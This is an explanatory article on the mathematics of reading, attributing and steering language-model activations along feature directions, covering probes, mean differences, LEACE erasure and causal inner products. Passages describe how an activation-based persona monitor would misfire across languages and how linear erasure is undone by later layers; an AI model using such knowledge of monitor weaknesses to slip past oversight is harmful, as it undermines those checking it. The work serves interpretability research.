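# Projecting neural network activations onto feature directions to detect, attribute and intervene

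## Activations, directions and the three uses of a dot product

A neural network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it holds an intermediate result as a list of numbers. People can rarely interpret a single number from the list, so researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks, often work with weighted sums. They look for a fixed set of weights that makes the sum rise and fall with some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, how favourable a film review is, or the birth year of the person a sentence mentions. The set of weights is a direction, and the weighted sum is a dot product. Researchers use the dot product to detect the property, to attribute a prediction by splitting a score among the parts of the network that contributed to it, and to intervene by moving the network's internal state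 along the direction and observing what the network then does.

This work usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent properties as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for the phrase found 11 new papers from 2023 and 447 from 2025. It points out that a substantial part of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method rather than testing it.

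### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises that list layer by layer. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one token position, for one input. It has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Two numbers are enough to show every operation that follows, so let the activation be a = (2, 1). It can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (2, 1), which is why mathematicians call such a list a vector.

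The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) work on each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the activation. Each adds a vector of its own to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any depth, then,

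a = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and each c is what one component wrote. To keep the example small, leave the embedding out and suppose that two components wrote (2.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Adding entry by entry gives (2, 1).

Each attention head in a layer can have its own term in the sum, although the usual textbook formula stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products to the stream gives the same answer. The sum is exact in that sense, but it records only what each component added on this input. Later components compute their vectors from what earlier ones left in the stream, so the sum does not show what the total would have been with one component missing.

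Elhage and colleagues draw another consequence from the additive structure. Rotating the whole space of activations, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. We therefore have no more reason to expect meaning in the first entry of an activation than in any weighted mixture of entries, which is a good reason to look for directions.

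### Reading along a direction

A direction is a vector of length one, or unit vector. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length: for u = (0.6, 0.8) it is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results,

a·u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_d u_d

with d the number of entries. In the example this is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and that number is the *reading* of a along u. Geometrically, drop a perpendicular from the tip of a onto the line through u, and its foot lies 2.0 units from the origin. The insistence on length one is a matter of units. The vector (3, 4) points the same way as u but has length 5, and its dot product with a is 10.

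The reading splits the activation into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to it:

a = (a·u)u + r

Here the part along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder r is (0.8, −0.6). The remainder does not affect the reading, so the activations (2, 1), (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 2.5) all give 2.0, even though the network may treat them differently.

Detection involves little more than computing the reading at some layer, perhaps averaging it over the tokens of a reply, and comparing it with a threshold.

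### Dividing the reading among components

School algebra's rule for multiplying out brackets holds for dot products too. Because the activation is a sum, its reading is the sum of the readings of its terms:

a·u = e·u + c₁·u + … + cₙ·u

The share of component i is cᵢ·u. In the example, the first component has a share of 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, and the second has −0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.5. The shares add up to 2.0, the activation's dot product with u. A share is negative when the component points against the direction.

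The most common application uses a direction from the network's output end. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the score (the logit) is the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector. Direct logit attribution splits this score into contributions from the network's components. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also splits each attention head's contribution by token position, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it draws from. The split makes it possible to compare how much of a score came through that head from the system's instructions and how much from a user's conflicting request. Like most such derivations, the paper's derivation ignores the normalisation step that transformers apply before computing the scores.

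### Changing the activation along a direction

The simplest intervention is *steering*, which adds a multiple of the direction:

a′ = a + αu

Adding αu to an activation raises the reading by α, since u·u = 1. Adding 3u to the example gives (3.8, 3.4), with a reading of 5. A negative α lowers the reading. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the same vector for measurement and intervention. A dot product at layer 20 measures how strongly a trait is present, and adding a positive or negative multiple of the vector at that layer pushes the model towards the trait or away from it.

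*Projecting out* subtracts the part of the activation that lies along u:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give this formula and the one for steering as the two popular interventions, and observe that projecting out needs no choice of strength but also permits no partial effect. Setting the reading to a chosen value t covers the ground between:

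a′ = a + (t − a·u)u

For t = 4 the result is (3.2, 2.6). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of this operation on a direction that separates a chatbot's ordinary assistant manner from the way it plays other characters. The method leaves readings in the normal range unchanged and raises those below a floor t to t, using a′ = a + max(0, t − a·u)u. In the example, a floor of 4 would give the same result as before, and a floor of 1 would leave the activation unchanged.

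*Interchange* takes the value from a second input. If the network's activation on that input, at the same place, is b, then

a′ = a + (b·u − a·u)u

With b = (0, 5), the reading taken from b is 4, and the result is again (3.2, 2.6). Nothing else about b affects the result, because the remainder comes from a.

All these formulas add some multiple of u and leave r unchanged, but they affect the differences between inputs differently. If two inputs have readings of 2 and 5, steering by 3 changes them to 5 and 8, so the difference is still 3. Setting both readings to 4 removes the difference, as does projecting out, which sets both to 0. An advantage of interchange is that the network produced the new value on a real input, although it may never have produced that value together with this remainder.

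An edit along u that leaves r unchanged can still change other properties. If a second property lies along w = (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to u, adding 3u raises the reading along w from 2 to 3.8. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of this interference is unavoidable, because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more independent properties than dimensions must let some of them overlap.

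### Why the origin and the scale matter

Zero is not a neutral reading. Suppose that the average activation over ordinary text is μ = (3, 1). Its reading along u is 2.6, so the example's 2.0, though positive, is lower than usual. Subtracting the average first gives the centred reading:

(a − μ)·u = −0.6

Measuring from the average instead of zero also changes each component's share. If the first component writes (3.5, 0) on average and the second writes (−0.5, 1), their average shares are 2.1 and 0.5. The second component then accounts for a quarter of the raw reading but none of the departure from the average, because its output on this example equals its average output. Projecting out also depends on the choice of origin, though steering does not. Projecting out lowers the example's reading from 2.0, a little below the average of 2.6, to 0, far below it. An experimenter who wants to remove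 only what is peculiar to this input would set the reading to 2.6 instead.

Researchers also centre activations for this reason when they construct directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that together accounted for half of the variation there, and projected those directions out of the emotion vectors. This removed some token-to-token noise, but their qualitative findings held without it.

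A reading also depends on scale, because it equals the length of the activation times the cosine of its angle with u. In the example, the length is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the cosine is 0.89. Doubling the activation to (4, 2) doubles the reading but leaves the cosine unchanged. Whether the reading or the cosine matters depends on how the network treats length, and current transformers mostly discard it. Before a component reads from the stream, a normalisation step divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, which makes (2, 1) and (4, 2) identical. Vu and Nguyen conclude that direction, not magnitude, carries the representation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) supports this for the concepts it covers. Its classifiers worked about as well when trained on activations of equalised length as on the raw ones, and performed near chance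 when trained on length alone. The cosine is still an imperfect substitute for the reading, because normalisation also multiplies each entry by its own learned constant, which changes angles somewhat, and because the cosine, like the reading, depends on the origin. In the example, centring changes the cosine from 0.89 to −0.6.

Vu and Nguyen describe activation length as growing exponentially across layers, and plot the growth for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A raw reading may therefore rise from one layer to the next only because the activations got longer. *A Geometric Account* reports that length varies widely between inputs at most layers of the Gemma models, but varies less in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models.

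For steering this means that a strength is meaningless without a length to set beside it. Adding 3u overwhelms an activation of length 2.24 and would be a six per cent nudge to one of length 50. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the strength a fraction of the activation's own length,

a′ = a + α|a|u

and tries values of α from 0 to 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a fraction as well, on the ground that activations lengthen with model size. Sofroniew and colleagues and Lu and colleagues take the average length at the layer over a large dataset, so that every token receives the same push. How far raw figures can mislead is plain from *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which reports steering strengths of 40 to 60 in a Qwen model whose activations have a length of about 430 at the layer in question. In models with activations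 of length 50 or so, a strength of about 7 does the same. The paper puts the difference down to four-bit quantisation, a way of storing a model's weights with less precision. Whatever the cause, the fractions agree at roughly a tenth.

Readings along different directions or at different layers need a common scale before they can be compared. The usual method is to subtract the mean reading on reference text for that direction and layer, then divide by the standard deviation. The result measures how unusual a reading is, but only to the extent that the reference text resembles the text being analysed. Lu and colleagues, for example, set a floor at the 25th percentile of readings from English conversations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the same model, Qwen3-32B, along the same English direction while it behaved normally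 in 31 languages. The model's average reading was above the floor only in English, so a monitor with that threshold would have flagged its ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages.

The direction itself also shifted with the language. When Yoo and colleagues constructed it afresh in each one, its cosine with the English version ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two independent English constructions agreed at 0.969. Noise explains only part of this, since two Swahili constructions agreed with each other at 0.886. (A language model did the translating, without human checks, so some of the gap may belong to the prompts.)

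### Where directions come from

The cheapest recipe is the *mean difference*: average the activations on inputs with the property, subtract the average on inputs without it, and divide by the length of the result. Lu and colleagues obtained their direction this way, as the average activation in the model's default manner minus the average over the characters it fully took on. Vu and Nguyen compute a candidate at two points in every layer and keep the one most similar to the rest. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) has a variant for single concepts, which takes the activation h at a noun, subtracts the average μ over a whole list of nouns, and rescales:

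u = (h − μ) / |h − μ|

It omits the rescaling for Gemma-3 because that model's activation vectors are so long. Dividing by the length also discards the distance between the two averages.

A *trained probe* uses the same labelled activations to fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b predicts the label as well as possible. The direction is the unit vector w/|w|, and b sets the threshold. Because the weights are fitted only to predict the label, they may partly serve to cancel unrelated variation. This makes the direction a *filter*, not the *pattern* along which the activation moves when the property changes.

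The *output token's own vector* needs no labelled data because it is already part of the network. It is used in direct logit attribution and also helps interpret directions obtained in other ways. Sofroniew and colleagues took the dot product of each emotion vector with every output token's vector, and found that "urgent" and "bankrupt" scored among the highest for the vector they had labelled "desperate".

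*Dictionary learning* looks for many directions at once without being told which properties to seek. Its usual instrument, the sparse autoencoder, is a small second network that learns to rebuild activations as a constant plus a sum of a few vectors from a large stock:

a ≈ k + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the basic version, each strength fᵢ is the dot product of the activation with another vector, gᵢ, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Each dictionary entry therefore has one vector for reading (gᵢ) and another for writing (dᵢ). Training does not force the two to match, so "the direction" of a feature could refer to either.

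*Distributed alignment search* optimises for the effect of an intervention. It takes pairs of inputs that differ in the property, performs the interchange, and adjusts the direction until the output changes, as often as possible, to what the other input's value would imply. Lee and colleagues write the intervention as

a′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)Ra + ΠRb]

Here R rotates the space, Π keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, I is the identity, and Rᵀ rotates back. When Π keeps a single coordinate, the expression reduces to the interchange formula above. The method can also swap several coordinates at once, for properties that need more than one.

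### Three senses of "faithful"

These recipes have different targets, and there is no general reason to expect them to produce the same vector. Calling a direction faithful can therefore mean three different things. The direction may *track* the property, so that its readings rise and fall with it. It may lie *where the network writes* the property, so that the activation moves along the direction when the property changes. Or the network may *use* the direction, so that later components, and finally the output, depend on the reading. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and hold that a linear probe alone is evidence only of formation. A successful probe also doesn't show where the network writes the property, so that claim should be kept separate from tracking.

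Even in two dimensions, some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a component writes a property along (1, 0), and every later component uses only the second entry. Then (1, 0) tracks the property and is the direction the network writes it along, but the network does not use that direction.

Detection only requires that the dot product track the feature on the kind of text the detector will be used on. A filter that the network never writes along is acceptable, and often works better than the alternatives.

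In attribution, the components' shares of the score add up exactly for any direction, even a random one, so exact addition is no evidence that the direction means anything. To conclude that a particular head wrote a property into the stream, we need a direction along which the network writes that property, and to explain a prediction, we need a direction that the output depends on. The output token's vector meets the second condition by construction, apart from normalisation, so direct logit attribution is better justified than dividing up an arbitrary probe's score.

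Pushing an activation along a direction has no effect if later components do not use that direction. Projecting out a direction to remove a property also requires that the network write the property along that direction. Otherwise, the property remains in the rest of the activation. A change in the output is by itself weak evidence that the network uses the direction, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the network. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* therefore sets a stricter test for a causal claim. The direction must raise the probability of its target relative to that of a control concept, the control's direction must reverse the effect, and random directions of the same length must have neither effect.

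## What the mathematics says a dot product measures

What a reading measures depends on what the activation contains. The usual assumption, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is a weighted sum with one term for each property of the input:

a = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_m p_m + n

Here pᵢ is a fixed unit vector for property i, sᵢ is the property's strength, which varies with the input, and n is noise. Unlike the sum over components, which is exact, this sum is a hypothesis. The results on interference and storage below hold only to the extent that the hypothesis is true.

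### Interference

Since p₁·p₁ = 1, the reading along the first property's direction is

a·p₁ = s₁ + s₂(p₂·p₁) + s₃(p₃·p₁) + … + n·p₁

The reading is therefore the wanted strength plus a fraction of every other strength whose direction is not perpendicular to p₁. These extra terms are interference. If the directions for truth and formality had a cosine of 0.3, a formality of 5 would add 1.5 to a text's truth reading.

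Some overlap is unavoidable when properties outnumber dimensions, so the size of these terms matters. If the directions are random unit vectors, we can rotate the space so that one of any two becomes (1, 0, …, 0). Their dot product is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The dot product averages zero, and its typical size is therefore 1/√d. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has a width of 4,096 dimensions, which gives a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016.

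If 50 other properties are active at strength 1, each adds or subtracts about 0.016. Some of these contributions cancel, so the total is typically √50/64 ≈ 0.11. An error of this size is tolerable when the strength being measured is either 0 or 1.

The estimate is optimistic in three ways. The 50 contributions could all have the same sign on some input and add up to 0.78. Strengths can also be unequal, and one property at strength 20 by itself adds 0.31. Most importantly, a trained network's directions are not random draws from the whole space. If they all lay within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 1/10, and the 50 properties would contribute about 0.71.

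### How many properties a layer can hold

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study interference as a question about storage and distinguish two claims that researchers have often treated as one. *Linear representation* is the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, as in the formula above. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that every property has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the property's strength to within a small error ε. The vector used to read a property need not be the one that represents it in the sum.

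Suppose there are m properties, of which at most k are active on any input. Classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the properties' strengths from the activation if any method is allowed. The method is to search, among all the sets of strengths that would produce the activation, for the one with the smallest total size, which a dot product cannot do. Garg and colleagues prove that recovery by dot products requires on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough.

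In each of these formulas, the number of properties m appears only inside a logarithm, so m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling k, the number of properties active at once, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for unrestricted recovery but roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading with dot products.

The square arises because the reading must be accurate on every permitted input, including one where all the interfering terms have the same sign. To keep k such terms below ε in total, each cosine must be below ε/k. Cosines between random directions are about 1/√d, so d must be of order k²/ε², with an additional logarithmic factor because the limit must hold for all pairs of the m directions. The requirement is much weaker for average inputs, as the gap between 0.11 and 0.78 in the example suggests. The bounds also omit constants and describe what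 a layer could hold rather than what training puts there, so they cannot be used to calculate how many properties a particular model stores.

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to yes/no properties when each probe has a constant and a non-linear activation function. For these properties, the bound therefore also covers neurons, which apply a threshold after taking a dot product.

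In their account, accurate reading requires each property's vector in the sum to be nearly perpendicular to the reading vectors of the other properties, but the vectors in the sum may be far from perpendicular to one another. In one of their examples, the network represents "cat" along (1/2, √3/2) and "happy" along (1, 0), which are only 60 degrees apart. The reading vectors (0, 2/√3) for "cat" and (1, −1/√3) for "happy" still recover both strengths exactly. A cosine of 0.5 between two properties' directions therefore doesn't prove that later layers confuse the properties.

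### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign that the corresponding electrode or brain region carried the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains that this inference fails because the weights are a filter, and only the pattern shows where the property appears in the data. The paper also shows how to correct the inference.

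Take a property with direction p = (1, 0) and a distractor, some other property that happens to be present, with direction q = (0.6, 0.8). Call their strengths s and t. Let s be 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", equally often, and let t vary independently of s with mean 0 and variance 1. Without noise, the activation is

a = sp + tq = (s + 0.6t, 0.8t)

The reading along p is s + 0.6t, which has a correlation of 0.86 with s. The vector w = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to q, so the reading along w is 0.8s. Dividing w by 0.8 gives the weights f = (1, −0.75), which recover s exactly. The second entry of the activation contains only the distractor, but its weight in f is large because subtracting 0.75 times that entry cancels the distractor in the first.

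So w is a better detector than the property's own direction. It is a worse direction for steering. Written in terms of p and q,

w = 1.25p − 0.75q

and adding w to an activation therefore raises the property by 1.25 and lowers the distractor by 0.75. Adding p raises the property by 1 and leaves the distractor alone. An experimenter who checked the result with the filter would not notice the side effect. The filter's reading rises by 1 when we add w and by only 0.8 when we add p, so w would even look like the better choice.

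Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, use a nearly identical example to show how little we can learn about the property from a filter. In this two-dimensional case, the filter must stay perpendicular to the distractor q, so it rotates when we rotate q. If we rotate p instead, the filter stays on the same line and only its length and sign need adjusting, so we could not work out p from the filter alone.

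With the activations as well, we can recover the pattern. Let ŝ = f·a be the filter's reading, measured from its average. We want a vector g that accounts for everything in the activation that varies in step with the reading:

a = ŝg + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(a, ŝ) = g Var(ŝ). The left-hand side equals Σf, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how each pair of entries varies together. Hence

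g = Σf / Var(ŝ)

or, as far as direction goes, the pattern is the covariance of the activations times the filter. Haufe and colleagues prove that this solution is unique, and extend it to several filters at once. In the example, the rows of Σ are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so Σf = (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is p.

Filter and pattern point the same way only if multiplying by Σ does not turn the filter. The simplest case is when the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues remark that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated entries, and a network that stores its properties along overlapping directions is unlikely to have them either. Kindermans and colleagues describe a related case, in which there is no distractor and the noise is equally strong in every direction. No choice of weights can then cancel the noise, and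 the smallest weight vector that recovers the property points along the pattern. (Penalising large weights while training a probe also pulls the filter towards the pattern.)

The discrepancy can be large. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the group averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second entry has the same average in both groups. But the two entries are negatively correlated within each group, so the best linear classifier gives the second entry twice the weight of the first, even though the second entry contains no information about the group by itself. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first entry alone. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern (1, 0).

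For a yes/no property we can get the pattern without training a classifier. Let y be 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest, let π be the share of inputs with it, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two groups' average activations. Then

Cov(a, y) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the mean difference multiplied by a positive number. A probe fitted to the label by least squares has weights f = Σ⁻¹Cov(a, y), so Σf is again Cov(a, y). Converting such a probe into a pattern leads back to the mean difference exactly.

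Neither calculation can separate properties that occur together in the data. Suppose that in the examples somebody collected, the distractor averages 0.5 when the answer is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". The mean difference is then 2p + q = (2.6, 0.8), about 17 degrees away from p, and the covariance formula gives the same tilted direction. The filter f still recovers s exactly in this noise-free example, so the correlation can spoil the pattern while leaving the probe's accuracy perfect. (With noise, the probe would begin to use the distractor as evidence too.)

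This is why Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recommend the mean difference conditionally in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. It estimates the direction along which activations change with a concept if that direction is fixed and the experimenter controls the other factors. To find the direction for a photograph's background, they used pictures of 64 birds, each shown once against land and once against water. Subtracting the average activation for one background from the average for the other cancels everything about the birds themselves.

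### What it takes to erase a property

The choice between filter and pattern has a further consequence for projecting out. In the original example, with s and t independent, projecting out the unit filter w gives

a − (a·w)w = (0.36s + 0.6t, 0.48s + 0.8t) = (t + 0.6s)q

The filter's reading is now zero on every input, but the remaining activation still depends on s. Its strength along q has a correlation of 0.51 with the property, so a newly trained linear probe would do better than chance. If the distractor were constant, the new probe would recover the property perfectly. The old probe's failure is therefore no evidence that the property has been erased, and testing for erasure requires training a new probe on the edited activations. Projecting out p instead of the filter leaves (0, 0.8t), which does not depend on s.

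*LEACE* (2023) shows, without assuming the linear representation hypothesis, that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average penalty than the best constant guess, for any penalty convex in the prediction, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. Squared error and the cross-entropy that language models train on are both such penalties. An equivalent condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

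If all groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant under a convex penalty. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each activation with its group's average never raises the predictor's average penalty. Because the group averages are equal, this replacement gives the predictor the same input every time, so its prediction is constant.

An edit of the form a′ = Pa + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector, therefore erases a yes/no property in this sense exactly when P sends the mean difference to zero. Projecting out the mean difference meets this condition, but projecting out a filter does so only if the filter is parallel to the mean difference.

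Many edits meet the condition, and the method that gives *LEACE* its name (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, by average squared distance. Its formula in the paper works for any number of groups. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally and without correlation in all directions, a step called whitening, then projects out the part associated with the label and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no property with mean difference δ and overall average μ, the formula reduces to

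a′ = a − [f·(a − μ) / (f·δ)] δ, where f = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE thus uses the filter f to measure how much of the property is present, and subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. In the example, the result is a′ = a − sp = tq, which leaves the distractor intact and has an average squared change of 1. Projecting out p changes the activation by (s + 0.6t)p, an average squared change of 1.36, because it also removes the part of the distractor that lies along p. A perpendicular projection is the smallest edit that lands on a given subspace. Erasure only requires equal group averages, so a smaller edit can suffice, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. The same LEACE edit is optimal for every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

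*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses SPLINCE, a variant that keeps the guarantee while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label of a task the user still wants to perform.

The guarantee holds only for the data that supplied the averages, so it doesn't mean the property is gone. In the version of the example where the distractor tends to accompany the property, projecting out the mean difference (2.6, 0.8) leaves an activation that varies with 0.8t − 0.4s. On those data, this has no correlation with s because the contributions from t and s cancel. On new data where s and t are independent, the correlation is −0.45, and the property is linearly readable again.

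Convexity is also a restriction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the groups with and without a property have equal averages. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A few extreme activations can make the averages equal without making the groups hard to tell apart. If nine in ten examples with the property score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every example without it scores 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

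Erasing what a dot product can detect at one layer does not stop non-linear probes or later layers from using other differences between the groups. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to the background of bird photographs at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, while training the whole network. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe reached 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Both linear detectors recovered within two layers. The two groups had the same average at layer 9 but spread out around it in different directions, and the next layers could turn this difference in spread back into a difference in averages.

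### An inner product that links measuring and intervening

The covariance formula finds the pattern from data. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a connection between measuring and intervening in the network's own output weights. Their setting is the last layer, where the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(a·v_y), with a the final activation and v_y the token's output vector. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

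log [P(queen) / P(king)] = a·(v_queen − v_king)

A concept is defined here by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the output vectors in every pair differ in the same direction, γ, then by the formula the reading along γ determines the log odds of the concept, up to a positive factor that depends on the word pair. This makes γ a measuring direction. Because γ comes from word pairs alone, it cannot pick up accidental correlations in a dataset, as a trained probe can. For example, if French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender might learn to respond to French.

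To study intervention, Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the odds of only one concept. If the final activations for all such pairs differ along a common direction λ, then λ is a steering direction. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value, as with gender and the choice between English and French. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's λ has a positive dot product with that concept's γ and a zero dot product with the γ of every concept separable from it. Adding λ therefore shifts the odds for its own concept without changing the odds for separable ones.

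This is the relation between patterns and filters again. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (0, 1.25) recover the distractor's strength exactly. Adding p leaves the distractor unchanged because p is perpendicular to those weights.

Calculating λ from γ requires deciding which directions count as perpendicular, and training does not determine this. If we multiply all the output vectors by any invertible matrix, and the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, every a·v_y stays the same. The network's predictions therefore do not change, but the angle between two measuring directions generally does. The previous section mentioned a more limited change, rotating the whole space, which preserves angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the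 same. The cosine between two directions is meaningful if only representations that differ by a rotation count as the same, but not if representations that differ by any invertible matrix do.

Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a definition. An inner product is a generalised dot product γᵀMγ′, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. They call an inner product *causal* if it makes the measuring directions of every two separable concepts perpendicular. If a causal inner product exists, then a concept with measuring direction γ has steering direction λ = Mγ. This is because Mγ has a dot product of zero with the measuring directions of all concepts separable from that one, and if there are enough of these concepts, only one line in the space satisfies that condition.

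"Enough" is a strong condition. The proof requires d − 1 concepts, each separable from the first, whose measuring directions together with γ span the whole space. For LLaMA-2 that means 4,095 of them. To find M in practice, the paper also assumes that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, what it expresses about one concept is uncorrelated with what it expresses about any separable concept. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. These assumptions still leave d free numbers in M. The authors state that they have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1, which gives

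λ = C⁻¹γ

with C the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary.

The formula of Haufe and colleagues would instead turn the same measuring direction into Σγ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. It describes how activations vary with the reading, whereas the formula using C⁻¹ describes which edit would leave the odds of separable concepts unchanged. The two results agree in direction if Σ is proportional to C⁻¹, but neither derivation implies that it is.

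The experiments used 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences within the concept's word pairs aligned much better with its direction than the differences between random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When testing a word pair, the researchers left it out of the average used to compute the concept's direction. The direction from French to Spanish also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. This is good evidence of tracking, because the researchers built the French-to-Spanish direction only from word pairs.

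In the steering test, adding enough of the gender λ to the final activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The same edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". Adding αλ changes the log odds of "King" over "king" by αλ·(v_King − v_king), regardless of the context. The result therefore confirms that the estimated directions have the intended geometry with respect to the output vectors, but it is not evidence that earlier layers write gender along λ.

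Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues argue more firmly that the theory starts from a formula that applies only immediately before the output, so citing it to support directions at earlier layers goes beyond what it establishes. Most detection and steering takes place at earlier layers, so the theory does not cover much of the work that relies on the linear representation hypothesis.

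Relying on word pairs is also restrictive. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so truthfulness has no such pairs. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. They instead take activation differences between contrasting prompts, scale each difference to length one and add them up. This extends the approach to concepts like truthfulness, but there is no longer a proof that the resulting direction leaves separable concepts unchanged.

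Critics have also questioned the evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64, so unrelated concepts would look nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the paper and to a later one on hierarchical concepts. It claims that the reported geometry appears "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Lee and colleagues cite further work showing that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even without causal separability. The inner product based on C⁻¹ amounts to whitening the output vectors, so it would tend to produce small cosines even if the theory were wrong.

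The objection does not affect the algebra or the evidence from the Wikipedia passages. It also does not explain why some pairs in the experiment were clearly not perpendicular. Most of these were pairs of related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages, and random directions would not form such groups. The groups show that the directions reflect similarity of meaning, but they cannot establish that this inner product is the right one.

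## Experiments where the right answer is known in advance

In an ordinary network nobody knows the true direction of a property, so a direction that scores well may be the right one or may only happen to correlate with the property. Even a perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that the direction is right. When *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic-regression probes for 148 concepts, every probe classified all of its training examples correctly. The activations had far more entries than there were examples, which almost guarantees this result. For activations with d entries, a probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers (d weights and a constant), and n examples impose n conditions on them. If n is smaller than d + 1, then, barring exact coincidences among the activations, infinitely many probes reproduce the labels, even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin.

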